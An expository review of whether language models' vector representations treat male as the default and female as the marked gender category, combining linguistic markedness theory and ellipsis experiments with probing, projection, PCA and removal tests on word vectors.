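# Male as the default and female as the marked category in language models' representations of gender

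## Gender categories, default values and word vectors

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. In doing so, it learns patterns involving gender, such as that *she* tends to follow *mother* or that texts mention more male plumbers than female ones, and stores them as numbers. In many languages the masculine form of a noun also serves as the general one (a mixed class of Spanish pupils are *alumnos*), while the feminine form is for women and girls only. Researchers who study the insides of language models have asked whether the stored numbers have the same asymmetry, with male as the default unless something indicates female, or whether they represent male and female as two ends of one scale.

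### Three kinds of gender

Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning. *Mother* means a female parent, so using it for a man is a mistake. Stereotypical gender comes from social expectations, such as many English speakers' expectation that a nurse will be a woman and a pilot a man, though neither noun excludes anyone. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026), a collection of English test sentences for language models, separates the two. A model that continues a sentence about a woman with *she* has used English correctly, but one that does the same for a nurse has made a guess that would be different in another period or culture.

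Grammatical gender is a system of agreement between words. Spanish *mesa*, "table", is feminine because it takes the article *la* and feminine adjectives, not because it has anything to do with women. With nouns for people, agreement can be the only sign of the person's gender. Italian *insegnante*, "teacher", has one form for everybody, so the adjective shows that *vecchia insegnante* is an old female teacher and *vecchio insegnante* an old male one. The example comes from *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a set of guidelines for labelling gender in translated text, which also repeats a common division of languages into three groups. Finnish and Hungarian have no gender in their nouns or pronouns. English and Danish have mostly genderless nouns but separate pronouns for men and women. The Romance and Slavic languages give their nouns a gender and make other words agree with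 it. Even a genderless language can mark women, though. Hungarian forms *doktornő*, "female doctor", by adding a suffix that means "woman" to a neutral noun.

One word can have all three kinds of gender at once. Italian *infermiera* is grammatically feminine, means a female nurse, and names a job that people associate with women. The kinds can also overlap in nouns for things. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) gives the example of Spanish *luna* ("moon"), a feminine noun that literature often links with softness and emotion, and *sol* ("sun"), a masculine noun linked with strength. In such texts the article and the associations occur together, so a measurement of "gender" in a Spanish model trained on them may combine several things.

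### Marked and unmarked

If someone asks whether there is an actor in a photograph, Meryl Streep and Robert Redford are both good answers. If the question is about an actress, only Streep will do. *Gender asymmetries in ellipsis* (Sprouse, Messick and Bobaljik, 2021) uses the pair *actor* and *actress* to explain an idea that the linguist Roman Jakobson put forward in 1932. *Actress* is the marked member of the pair, with an extra ending and the extra meaning "female". *Actor* is the unmarked member, and on Jakobson's analysis it leaves gender open rather than meaning "male actor".

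*Actor* often refers to a man, and Jakobson's explanation was that hearers infer this from the absence of a feminine mark. The speaker could have said *actress* but did not, so the person is presumably not a woman, and if there are only two options, he must be a man.

Not every pair works this way. A question about a prince can have "Prince William" as an answer but not "Princess Anne", so *prince* has "male" in its meaning just as *princess* has "female", even though only *princess* has a suffix. Sprouse and colleagues' analysis therefore needs three values for the gender in a noun's meaning: female, male and unspecified.

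The terms for these two patterns come from the study of speech sounds. *Markedness* (Bybee 2010) reports that Nikolai Trubetzkoy defined a privative opposition as one in which one member has a feature that the other lacks, as the sound *m* has nasality and *b* does not. In an equipollent opposition, the two members are logically on a par, and neither is the absence of the other. For example, speakers form *p* and *t* at different places in the mouth. Trubetzkoy also recognised gradual oppositions, in which a feature varies by degree, such as vowel height. *Actor* and *actress* form a privative opposition in meaning, and *prince* and *princess* form an equipollent one.

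The unmarked member of a pair can "lack the feature" in two senses. In Jakobson's account, which Bybee summarises, it has a general reading, where the contrast is irrelevant (*actors earn little*), and a specific reading, where it stands for the opposite of the marked member (*actors and actresses*). In a privative opposition in this wider sense, the marked member has a property and the unmarked member leaves that property unspecified, so the reading depends on context.

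### How a model turns words into vectors

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. After *so long and thanks for*, the word *all* should get a high probability and *of* a low one. Other models, such as BERT, predict a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. Google released BERT in 2018, and many studies of gender have used it.

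A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers stored in a table that has one row for each token in the model's vocabulary. Each number is one dimension, and vectors in the standard size of BERT have 768 dimensions. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Words that occur in similar surroundings, such as *difficult* and *hard*, tend to end up with similar vectors, because similar vectors lead to similar predictions. Vectors can acquire associations with gender in the same way. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a model whose training text repeatedly includes sentences like *The professor said that he*, which may lead it to associate professors with male pronouns.

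At this stage, a token has the same vector in every sentence. Older systems such as word2vec use one fixed vector per word. In a modern model, the fixed vector is the input to a stack of layers, twelve in the standard BERT. *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, by velocityeleven, describes each layer as reading the vector, computing a contribution and adding it to the vector. Part of that contribution comes from attention, which moves information from one position in the sentence to another. In *She is a plumber*, attention can carry information from *she* to *plumber*, so that the vector for *plumber* after the last layer differs from the one in *He is a plumber*.

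The Dutch word *haar* means either "her" or "hair". Both meanings start from the same input vector, and only the layers above can use context to distinguish them. For this reason, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) left such words out of their list of gendered Dutch words in *Is She Even Relevant?*. When a word consists of several tokens, they average the tokens' vectors into one, as Xiao and Li also do.

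### Directions and projections

Researchers look for gender in a word's 768-number vector by finding a gender direction, a line through the space of vectors along which male and female words separate. The simplest method subtracts the average vector of a set of female words from the average vector of a set of male words. Xiao and Li compared this method with two more elaborate ones for grammatical gender, using nearly 6,000 Spanish and nearly 6,000 French nouns for inanimate things and four BERT-type models. Subtracting averages was best at removing grammatical gender from words like *mesa* without also removing the difference between *actor* and *actriz*.

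Projecting a vector onto a direction reduces it to one number, its position along that line, and discards everything else about the word it represents. The number comes from multiplying each number in the vector by the number in the same place in the direction, then adding up the results. For example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, and the vector (3, 1) projects onto it as 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. The vector (4, −3) is longer, but its projection is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 because it is at right angles to the direction.

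The position of zero on this line depends on the model's coordinate system, and all the words for people, including the neutral ones, might lie on the same side of it. Zero therefore does not necessarily mean "neutral", and the two signs do not necessarily mean "male" and "female".

### Probes, intercepts and recall

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's vectors, without changing the model, to test whether the vectors contain some piece of information. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the usual linear form as Wh + b, where *h* is the vector, *W* holds the weights and *b* is the intercept, a constant that doesn't depend on the input. With two classes, this reduces to a single score, the projection of *h* onto the weight vector plus *b*. The probe classifies the vector as "male" if the score is above zero and as "female" otherwise.

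In this invented example, eight words have the projections below on a direction that points towards female, and the probe's score is the intercept, here 1, minus the projection.

| Word | Projection | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.0 | 1.0 | male |
| father | 0.0 | 1.0 | male |
| king | 0.2 | 0.8 | male |
| actor | 0.4 | 0.6 | male |
| woman | 3.0 | −2.0 | female |
| mother | 2.0 | −1.0 | female |
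| queen | 0.6 | 0.4 | male |
| nun | 0.1 | 0.9 | male |

The probe classifies six of the eight words correctly, an accuracy of 75%. Recall, the share of a class's true members that the probe assigns to that class, is 100% for male words (four of four) and 50% for female words (two of four). The probe has no "neither" class. If the word *table* had a projection of 0, its score would be 1, all of it from the intercept, and the probe would classify it as male.

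If the intercept is lowered to 0.05 and the vectors stay the same, the probe correctly classifies *queen* and *nun* as female but misclassifies *king* and *actor* as female too. Female recall is now 100%, male recall is 50%, and accuracy is still 75%. A gap in recall can therefore reflect where the probe's boundary lies as much as how the model stores the two genders, and a reader who sees only the accuracy would not notice the change. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) criticizes most probing studies for reporting only accuracy and discarding the weights, which contain information about how concepts lie in relation to one another.

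High probe accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks because a linear probe can succeed on an untrained network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, generated artificial data from two known quantities and fed it to a small, untrained network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear readout recovered both quantities almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network. When they instead predicted the network's features from the two quantities, they could explain about 99% of the variation in the best trained network but only about 20% in the random one. The real models they later tested process images, but the point about random features is mathematical and does not depend on the kind of input. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information, as Bau Lab's *Tutorial*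 on these methods cautions about its own example.

### Three accounts of gender in a model

The opposite-poles account puts gender on a single scale, so a word that is more male is also less female. *Father* is towards one end, *mother* is towards the other, and *parent* is near a neutral midpoint.

The marked-female account applies Jakobson's analysis of *actor* and *actress* to language models. It posits a single gender feature, female, which a word's vector has or lacks. The vector for *mother* has this feature, while those for *father* and *parent* lack it and so look the same with respect to gender. On this account, the model has no separate feature for male and defaults to male when the female feature is missing.

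In the two-feature account, the model has a male feature and a female feature that vary independently. *Father* has the male feature, *mother* has the female feature, *parent* has neither, and a phrase such as *husband and wife* could have both. As in the opposite-poles account, the contrast is equipollent, because male is represented directly rather than by the absence of female.

A male default, a tendency to treat a person as male unless something indicates female, could arise under any of the three accounts. It follows most directly from the marked-female account. A model with opposite poles would also show it if the training texts had moved *plumber* and most other nouns for people to the male side. A model with two features would show it if it routinely activated the male one for people of unknown gender. A model that writes *he* after *the plumber said that* is therefore consistent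 with all three accounts. Klein and colleagues, who trained a Dutch BERT model and published their results in May 2026, concluded from its vectors that male and female are not opposite poles.

The position of words with no gender would distinguish the accounts most clearly, but most studies reveal little about it because they sort their words into male and female only. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), for instance, measures gender with 21 female and 21 male terms. A probe with two labels will separate the groups equally well whether the male words lie at −2 and the female words at +2, or at 0 and 4. Only a third group, of words with no gender, could show whether *parent* falls halfway between the two or among the male words. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026), a study of gender in fiction, makes the related criticism that much research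 on bias has taken the categories as fixed points and measured everything else against them.

The word lists used to find a gender direction are a further limitation because they rely heavily on pairs like *king* and *queen* or *father* and *mother*. Bobaljik and Zocca compared six languages and found that titles and kinship terms are exceptions to the marked and unmarked pattern, so a model could represent *father* and *mother* as equals and still represent *actor* as the general case. Rescigno and colleagues add a third label, tagging English words for people as feminine, masculine or ambiguous. They use the ambiguous tag for words like *parent* or *I* when nothing in the sentence indicates the person's gender. They dropped this tag for Italian, where they label a masculine form as masculine even if the translator meant it generically.

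## The masculine as the unmarked gender in linguistics

The marked-female account takes the idea of markedness from linguistics, where it began as a claim about speech sounds. German *d* and *t* contrast at the start of a syllable, but at the end speakers pronounce only *t*, so *Rad* ("wheel") and *Rat* ("advice") sound the same. This loss of contrast, called neutralisation, was Trubetzkoy's main evidence for which sound of a pair carries a "mark". Since *t* is the sound that remains, *d* is the marked one. Phonetics alone would not settle this, because *d* has voicing that *t* lacks, while *t* has a tenseness that *d* lacks. Markedness in this original sense was therefore a fact about the sound system of one language, as Haspelmath (2006) explains in *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)*, which traces the term's history and argues for abandoning it.

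Jakobson extended markedness from sounds to meanings in 1932. One of his examples was Russian *osël* ("donkey") and *oslica* ("female donkey"), which work like *actor* and *actress*. *Gender markedness* (Bobaljik and Zocca, 2010) quotes the general rule he drew from such cases. The marked category indicates that some property A exists, and the unmarked one "does not state whether A is present or not". Jakobson analysed Russian verbs in the same way. The perfective form presents an event as completed, and the imperfective leaves this open.

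According to Bybee, Jakobson later reduced all oppositions to this type and came to believe that the asymmetry pervades culture as well as language. He also allowed the unmarked value to differ between contexts.

### Greenberg's diagnostics

In 1966 the linguist Joseph Greenberg listed several properties that he expected to occur together in unmarked categories across languages. Three of them apply directly to gender: the unmarked form has no extra affix, speakers use it where the contrast is neutralised, and it appears more often in texts.

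The affix diagnostic clearly identifies the feminine as marked in *actress*, *oslica* and German *Ärztin* ("female doctor", from *Arzt*), but it is inconclusive for *king* and *queen*, which are unrelated in form, and for Brazilian Portuguese *médico* and *médica* ("doctor"), which differ only in their final vowel, so neither is longer.

Neutralisation concerns which form speakers use for a mixed group or a person of unknown gender. Portuguese speakers call a mixed group of doctors *os médicos*, which is masculine. Whether such a form can include females sometimes depends on the sentence. Haspelmath notes that "I saw a lion" can be true of a lioness, and that the German plural *Ärzte* can include women, but that a speaker who has seen a particular woman doctor would not say *Ich sah einen Arzt*. Spanish *padres* can mean "parents", but *padre* never means "mother". Speakers of Jarawara, an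 Amazonian language, instead use the feminine when they don't know a referent's sex.

The frequency diagnostic also does not match the other two. The table gives counts that Sprouse and colleagues report from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which contains over a billion words. The third column is based on their experiments, described below.

| Pair | Word with the suffix | Word that can cover both genders | More frequent word |
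|---|---|---|---|
| actor / actress | actress | actor | actor (33,187 to 18,776) |
| prince / princess | princess | neither | prince (30,609 to 17,993) |
| enchanter / enchantress | enchantress | enchanter | enchantress (155 to 72) |
| husband / wife | neither | neither | wife (182,348 to 132,345) |
| widow / widower | widower | unclear | widow (8,946 to 1,042) |

Of the pairs *actor*/*actress*, *enchanter*/*enchantress* and *prince*/*princess*, only the first has a masculine that is unmarked in form, frequency and meaning. *Enchanter* has no feminine suffix and can refer to a woman or a man, but it is rarer than *enchantress*. *Prince* is shorter and more frequent than *princess*, but it refers only to a man.

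### The ellipsis test

Ellipsis is the omission of words that a hearer can supply, as in "John is tall, and Mary is too". Bobaljik and Zocca used it to find out which nouns have gender in their meaning. Their test puts a noun in the first half of a sentence and a person of the other gender in the second:

- *John is an actor, and Mary is too.* (acceptable)
- *Mary is an actress, and John is too.* (unacceptable)
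- *Andrew is a prince, and Anne is too.* (unacceptable)
- *Anne is a princess, and Andrew is too.* (unacceptable)

The explanation assumes that the silent noun must be identical to the spoken one. In the first sentence, the hearer therefore supplies *actor*, which has no gender in its meaning and so does not clash with Mary. In the second, the hearer has to supply *actress*, which clashes with John, and cannot use *actor* instead because it is not the noun in the first half. In the third, the silent noun is *prince*. The sentence would be fine if *prince* were also genderless, so its failure is evidence that *prince* has "male" in its meaning. The fourth fails for the same reason as the second.

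Some English speakers find "Mary is a waiter" odd, although they accept "John is a waiter, and Mary is too". Bobaljik and Zocca attribute the oddness to competition between words. Speakers should use the most specific form that fits, and *waitress* is more specific than *waiter*. In the elliptical sentence, the identity requirement rules out *waitress*, so *waiter* has no competitor. This explanation restates Jakobson's inference from the unused feminine form as a principle of word choice.

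Russian *moskvič* and *moskvička* ("Muscovite") and German *Österreicher* and *Österreicherin* ("Austrian") show the same pattern in the test as *actor* and *actress*. Greek also has such nouns, and Adamson, Alexiadou and Anagnostopoulou (2025), in *Neuter Kinship and Ellipsis in Greek*, describe the meaning-based explanation as one view of them. Portuguese *médico* and *médica* behave differently, since either form can be the antecedent for the other. Bobaljik and Zocca suggest that this is because adjectives also take the endings -*o* and -*a*, and ellipsis generally ignores such endings. However, *médico* is still the unmarked form by the neutralisation diagnostic.

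Bobaljik and Zocca offer a tentative historical explanation for why titles are an exception. A king's wife becomes a queen, but a queen's husband does not become a king, so *queen* means something other than "female king". The Portuguese noun *embaixador* ("ambassador") fits this idea. It has two feminine forms, *embaixadora* for a woman who holds the post and *embaixatriz* for an ambassador's wife. "João is an *embaixador*, and Maria is too" is acceptable if Maria is an ambassador herself, but not if she is married to one.

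### Markedness against frequency

Haspelmath counts twelve senses in which linguists use "marked". A form can be marked because it has an extra suffix, is hard to pronounce, or is rare, whether in texts or among the world's languages. Haspelmath objects that these properties have plainer names and more concrete causes. Speakers save effort by giving frequent meanings short expressions, which is why a hen's egg is called an *egg* while an ostrich's is called an *ostrich egg*. If texts mention lions in general more often than female lions, the same principle explains the extra syllable in *lioness*.

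Haspelmath explains the two readings of an unmarked noun by inferences that become part of a word's conventional meaning. English speakers used *America* for the whole continent but mostly had one part of it in mind, and now the word means the United States. Inference alone would not explain how Russian speakers use *osël* (donkey) and *oslica* (female donkey). They can answer "Is that an *oslica*?" with "No, an *osël*", but nobody answers "Is that a bus?" with "No, a vehicle". *Osël* must therefore have partly acquired the conventional meaning "male donkey", and *prince* has fully acquired its male meaning. On this view, Jakobson's categories are stages of a historical process.

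Haspelmath suggests that frequency influences whether the male word in a pair can also cover females. *Bitch* is much rarer relative to *dog* than *queen* is to *king*, so we would expect *dog* to cover both sexes and *king* not to. Bobaljik and Zocca checked this against a small sample of pairs from the British National Corpus. *Dog* was indeed about 12 times as frequent as *bitch*, and *king* only 2.5 times as frequent as *queen*. Other pairs did not fit the pattern. The ratios of *actor* to *actress* (3.4 to 1) and *baron* to *baroness* (3.3 to 1) were nearly the same, but Bobaljik and Zocca classed only *actor* as covering both sexes. *Priest* was 30 times as frequent as *priestess*, about the same ratio as for *lion* and *lioness*, but for many speakers a priest can only be a man.

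Sprouse and colleagues then tested the two explanations on a much larger scale. If markedness explains the asymmetry, nouns should fall into two groups, apart from noise, but if relative frequency explains it, the asymmetry should grow steadily as the feminine word becomes rarer relative to the masculine one.

Their first experiment used 16 English noun pairs, eight that they expected to behave like *actor* and *actress* and eight like *prince* and *princess*. They recruited 3,072 people online and kept 2,612 after excluding non-native speakers and people who gave unusual ratings to the control sentences. Participants rated sentences on a seven-point scale. For each pair, the researchers varied whether the noun was masculine or feminine, whether the second person's name matched it in gender, and whether the second half of the sentence repeated the noun or left it out. They rescaled each participant's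 ratings so that one unit was one standard deviation of that person's scores.

When the noun was left out, a mismatched name lowered the rating by 0.15 after *actor* and by 0.83 after *actress*, an asymmetry of 0.68. The drops after *prince* and *princess* were 1.10 and 1.04, so there was almost no asymmetry. Of the 16 pairs, seven were clearly asymmetric and six clearly symmetric. The other three, *count*, *baron* and *widow* with their partners, were hard to classify. Sprouse and colleagues suspect that Americans are unsure whether a count is more like a prince or more like a doctor.

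The experiment also produced evidence against part of Bobaljik and Zocca's analysis. Participants readily accepted "John is an actor, and Mary is an actor too", although under their analysis the availability of *actress* should have blocked the second *actor*. Competition from the feminine form seems to have little effect on such judgments in English. The difference between *actor* and *prince* also appears without ellipsis.

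The second experiment extended the elliptical sentences to 58 pairs, nearly all that English has. After exclusions, there were 712 participants and about 25 ratings for each sentence type with each pair. For the 57 pairs with usable counts, relative frequency accounted for only 3% of the variation in the size of the asymmetry. The data were about 4.3 times as likely if there was no relationship as if there was one, which is moderate evidence against a relationship. *Actor* and *prince*, which illustrate the problem for the frequency explanation, are each about 1.7 or 1.8 times as common as their feminine partners.

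Sprouse and colleagues also looked for subsets of nouns in which the frequency explanation would seem to hold. They found some by dropping all words below certain frequencies, which may be why the explanation appeals to people. But most of the 10,000 random samples showed no relationship.

These results count against the specific claim that the present frequency ratio between two words determines whether the masculine is general. Haspelmath's wider argument is partly historical, and word counts from texts of 1990 to 2019 may not reflect usage in the period when *prince* acquired its meaning. Sprouse and colleagues accept that frequency may affect which word of a pair gets the suffix, and they do not regard the failure of one rival explanation as direct evidence for markedness. A result about human judgments also does not settle whether word frequency causes the defaults of a language model,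 which has only text to learn from.

### When the male word has the mark

In a few pairs, the male term has the extra material. English forms *widower* from *widow*, and people say *male nurse* to specify a man. Haspelmath treats such "markedness reversals" as natural consequences of frequency, with *priestess* coming from a profession dominated by men and *male nurse* from one dominated by women. A pair can also reverse over time. In some Mayan languages of Chiapas in Mexico, *čih* meant "deer", and people called the sheep that Europeans brought "cotton deer". As sheep became more important, *čih* came to mean "sheep", and Tzeltal speakers in Tenejapa now have to add a word for "wild" to mean a deer.

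The male noun *widower* is formed by adding a suffix to *widow*, but *widow* does not cover both sexes. If the suffix determined which word is general, *widow* would behave like *actor*, and "Mary is a widow, and John is too" would be acceptable. Participants in Sprouse and colleagues' first experiment gave that sentence low ratings. They rated "John is a widower, and Mary is too" somewhat higher, but still well below the equivalent sentence with *actor*.

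*Nurse* is a reversal only of stereotypical gender, since "Mary is a nurse, and John is too" is an ordinary sentence. *Cow* is closer to a true reversal, because speakers often use it for cattle of either sex, while a bull is always male. But *cow* is less than twice as common as *bull* in Bobaljik and Zocca's counts, a smaller ratio than for *king* and *queen*, so relative frequency fails to predict this case too.

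The default gender varies from word to word. A language model that learned these defaults accurately from English text would treat *actor* as covering both men and women, *prince* as male and *nurse* as probably female. An average over all nouns for people would hide these differences.

### How readers understand generic masculines

Jakobson's account implies that readers leave gender open when they meet a masculine noun, which is a claim that experiments have to test. Ebert, Hinterwimmer and colleagues describe the meaning of such nouns as hotly debated in *An experimental investigation of the denotation of German masculine nouns*.

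Misersky, Majid and Snijders, in *Grammatical Gender in German Influences How Role Nouns Are Interpreted*, recorded the brain activity of 20 people as they read German sentences. Each sentence introduced a group with a masculine noun such as *Studenten* ("students") or its feminine counterpart, then mentioned men or women in the group. Mentioning women after a masculine noun produced a late brain response that researchers associate with difficulty fitting new words into a sentence. Mentioning men after a feminine noun produced the same response, preceded by an additional, earlier one. Readers seem to have taken the masculine as male to some extent, though less firmly than they took the feminine as female. The sample was small, but the pattern suggests that the masculine form can be less specific than the feminine without being neutral.

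In another experiment, bilingual speakers of French and German read a masculine plural, such as the word for "nurses", and judged whether a pair of photographs, showing either two men or a man and a woman, could represent the group. The masculine form dominated their judgments, even though it can be generic in both languages. The plural article made no measurable difference, although German *die* looks like the feminine singular article and French *les* has no gender.

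In 2008 Pascal Gygax and Ute Gabriel found that readers of French were more likely to understand masculine nouns as male if the same text also included feminine ones. Jakobson's inference predicts this, because each feminine form reminds readers that the writer could have used one. English may have little competition between masculine and feminine forms, because many speakers now avoid *actress* and *waitress* and use *actor* for anyone in the profession.

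### The grammar of gender and the male norm

In *The Second Sex* (1949), the French philosopher Simone de Beauvoir wrote that man represents "both the positive and the neutral". She was describing society, but her description resembles Jakobson's analysis of the unmarked noun. Feminist scholars developed it into the thesis of the male norm, that people treat men as typical human beings and women as a special case. They argued that words like *actress* and the use of *man* for "human being" reinforce this habit. Psychologists have studied whether people reason this way, for example whether they explain a gap between male and female voters by how the women differ from the men.

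The masculine could be the unmarked gender in a language without its speakers regarding men as the typical people, and the reverse is also possible. The linguistic claim concerns which form speakers use when gender is unknown or irrelevant, and it can hold for a pair like *lion* and *lioness*, which doesn't involve anyone's social status. Speakers of a language without grammatical gender might still imagine a man when they hear the word for "doctor". Likewise, a feminine default in the grammar, as in Jarawara, is not evidence that speakers regard women as the typical people.

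English titles of nobility show that a social asymmetry between men and women does not always make the masculine noun generic. European rules of succession put men first, and women often held titles only through their husbands, so the asymmetry was unusually strong. Yet the masculine nouns *prince* and *king* cannot cover both genders, while *actor* and *waiter* can. "Mary is an actor" has become a common way to avoid drawing attention to a woman's gender.

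## How opposite poles and a marked category would differ in a vector space

The three accounts are simple to compare as formulas for a word's vector. *Father*, *mother* and *parent* share a vector c for their common content, such as being a relative and having a child. The accounts differ in what the model adds to c. In the table, g is a vector that points towards male, and m and f are the separate male and female vectors in the two-feature account.

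| Account | *father* | *mother* | *parent* | Gender coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite poles | c + g | c − g | c | +1, −1, 0 |
| Marked female | c | c − 2g | c | 0, −2, 0 |
| Two features | c + m | c + f | c | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) |

The marked-female formula subtracts 2g instead of g only to keep *father* and *mother* as far apart as in the first row. Real vectors would not fit any row exactly, because *father* can also mean a priest and *parent* is a more formal word than *mother*. The formulas describe the pattern that should remain after averaging over many such sets of words.

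Subtracting *mother* from *father* gives (c + g) − (c − g) = 2g on the opposite-poles account and c − (c − 2g) = 2g on the marked-female account. The difference between the two words therefore cannot show which account is right.

A probe has the same problem. If its score is the gender coordinate plus an intercept, opposite poles with an intercept of 0 give *father* a score of +1 and *mother* a score of −1. The marked-female coordinates with an intercept of 1 give the same scores, 0 + 1 = +1 for *father* and −2 + 1 = −1 for *mother*. Training sets the intercept to best separate the two groups, so accuracy and recall are the same in both cases. Only the score for *parent* differs. It is 0 with opposite poles and +1, the same as for *father*, with the marked-female coordinates.

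The size of the intercept doesn't help either, because the zero point is set by convention. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, explain this for the last step of a language model, where the model multiplies its current state by a vector for each word in the vocabulary and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. Adding the same vector to every word's vector changes all the scores by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. Subtracting 1 from the opposite-poles coordinates of *father* (+1), *mother* (−1) and *parent* (0) gives 0, −2 and −1. *Father* and *mother* now have their marked-female coordinates, but *parent* is still halfway between them.

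### The neutral-word test

To distinguish the two structures, researchers can set the average female word at −1 and the average male word at +1, then measure where words without gender fall. A position of 0 supports opposite poles, +1 supports female as the marked category, and −1 would mean that male is the marked category.

This scale cannot distinguish opposite poles from two features. If m and f are at right angles, *parent* still projects to the middle of the line from *mother* to *father*, as it would with opposite poles, but it lies off the line by half the distance between *mother* and *father*. Formality or another property shared by neutral words could also push them off the line, so a phrase with both genders would be a useful check. On the two-feature account, *husband and wife* should have the coordinates (1, 1).

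The right angle between m and f is an assumption. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks that had to store four artificial features in two dimensions. When two features never occurred together, the networks tended to store them in opposite directions. One person in a text is seldom both male and female, so a model that is short of dimensions might store f as −m. Its coordinates for *father*, *mother* and *parent* would then match the opposite-poles account, and the two features would cancel out in *husband and wife*.

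The choice of neutral words matters too, because stereotypes may have moved words like *plumber* towards male even under opposite poles. An average position of 0.5 could therefore mean that all the words are moderately male by association, or that half of them coincide with the male words while the other half are at the midpoint. A plot of the individual words would distinguish these cases.

Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, ran something close to this test on fastText, an older system with one fixed vector per word, trained on over 630 billion words of mostly English web text. They compared the directions of the vectors for 30 words for people, such as *someone* and *humanity*, with those for 36 words for men and 38 words for women. The words for people were closer to the words for men by 0.465 standard deviations, a medium-sized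 effect. This is evidence against the words for people lying exactly midway between the two groups, but it doesn't show whether they lie slightly towards the male side or fully among the male words.

Bailey and colleagues also tested whether stereotypes are asymmetric. Suppose *compassionate* has some of the female component and *brave* has none. On the marked-female account, words for women should be closer to *compassionate* than to *brave*, while words for men should be about equally close to both. On the opposite-poles account, words for men should be closer to *brave*. In two sets of personality traits, one of 145 words and one of 178, words for women were closer to traits considered typical of women, while words for men were not detectably closer to traits considered typical of either gender. A set of 252 verbs gave a similar result. The marked-female account predicts this pattern,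 although failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than finding one. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that Wolfe and Caliskan found a related pattern in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP is more likely to match white and male faces with the label "person".

### What centring the pairs removes

Many studies find their gender direction with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along which a set of points is most spread out, then the next such line at right angles to it, and so on. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, used a common version of the method on four models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. They took nine pairs such as *she* and *he*, subtracted each pair's midpoint from both members, and ran PCA on the resulting 18 vectors. They used the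 first component as their gender direction.

The formulas show what the subtraction does.

| Account | Midpoint | *father* minus midpoint | *mother* minus midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite poles | c | g | −g |
| Marked female | c − g | g | −g |
| Two features | c + (m + f)/2 | (m − f)/2 | −(m − f)/2 |

Any two points are equal and opposite when measured from their own midpoint. The centred pairs therefore lie on a single line through zero under all three accounts, and PCA finds that line. The two-feature account has a second dimension, m + f, but *father* and *mother* have equal amounts of it, so subtracting the midpoint removes it. In the four models the first component explained 32–42% of the variance, which is evidence that the pairs differ in a consistent way but fits all three accounts equally well. An and colleagues then checked the direction by using it to predict whether first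 names were male or female, which is again a two-way classification with a movable intercept.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use this cancellation on purpose. Their method learns only from the difference between the vectors of two texts. In one of their examples, "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes "ugly grey round metallic frame", so three of the five concepts change and the other two cancel out. This makes the changes easier to isolate, but it also removes a pair's position relative to neutral words.

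Subtracting the neutral word instead of the midpoint would preserve the evidence that distinguishes the three structures. Under opposite poles, *father* minus *parent* and *mother* minus *parent* are g and −g, which point in opposite directions. Under a marked female, they are 0 and −2g, so only one vector is nonzero. Under two features, they are m and f, which sit at an angle to each other.

### The removal test

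Another approach is to delete part of the gender information and see which pronoun then gets the higher probability. Let the model's score for *he* over *she* be the gender coordinate plus an output intercept. If the score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of *he*'s probability to *she*'s, 0 means the two are equally likely and +1 means *he* gets 73% of their combined probability.

On the marked-female account, the output needs an intercept to produce *he* when the female feature is missing. With an intercept of 1, *father* and *parent* score +1 and *mother* scores −1. Deleting the female signal moves *mother* from −2 to 0 on the gender axis, which raises its score to +1 and the share of *he* from 27% to 73%, the same as for *father*. There is no male signal to delete, so trying to remove one should leave *father* at 73%.

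If male and female are opposite poles and the output has no intercept, deleting the female signal moves *mother* from −1 to 0, where the output favors neither gender. Deleting the male signal also moves *father* to 0. With separate male and female features, the output again favors neither gender after the deletion, as long as that is its default when both features are absent.

Researchers usually delete a direction by setting every word's projection on it to zero, but zero may not be the neutral value. Suppose the marked-female coordinates are 5 for *father* and *parent* and 3 for *mother*, and the output intercept is −4. The scores are still +1 and −1, but setting all the coordinates to zero gives every word a score of −4, a strong preference for *she*. Moving every word to the average position of the neutral words avoids this error.

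*Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Dawkins, 2021) reports a result that resembles the marked-female prediction. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Neither "He prepared a meal" nor "She prepared a meal" follows from "A person prepared a meal", since the person could be of any gender. Dawkins trained a small inference model on GloVe vectors, which, like fastText's, are fixed for each word, and tested it with 1,968 starting sentences of this kind. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.88 that the sentence with *he* follows and 0.31 that the one with *she* does. Dawkins then applied a method that trains a classifier for gender, deletes the direction it uses, and repeats this until little gender information is left. Afterwards the probability was 0.87 for both pronouns, so *she* had come to behave like *he*, which had hardly changed.

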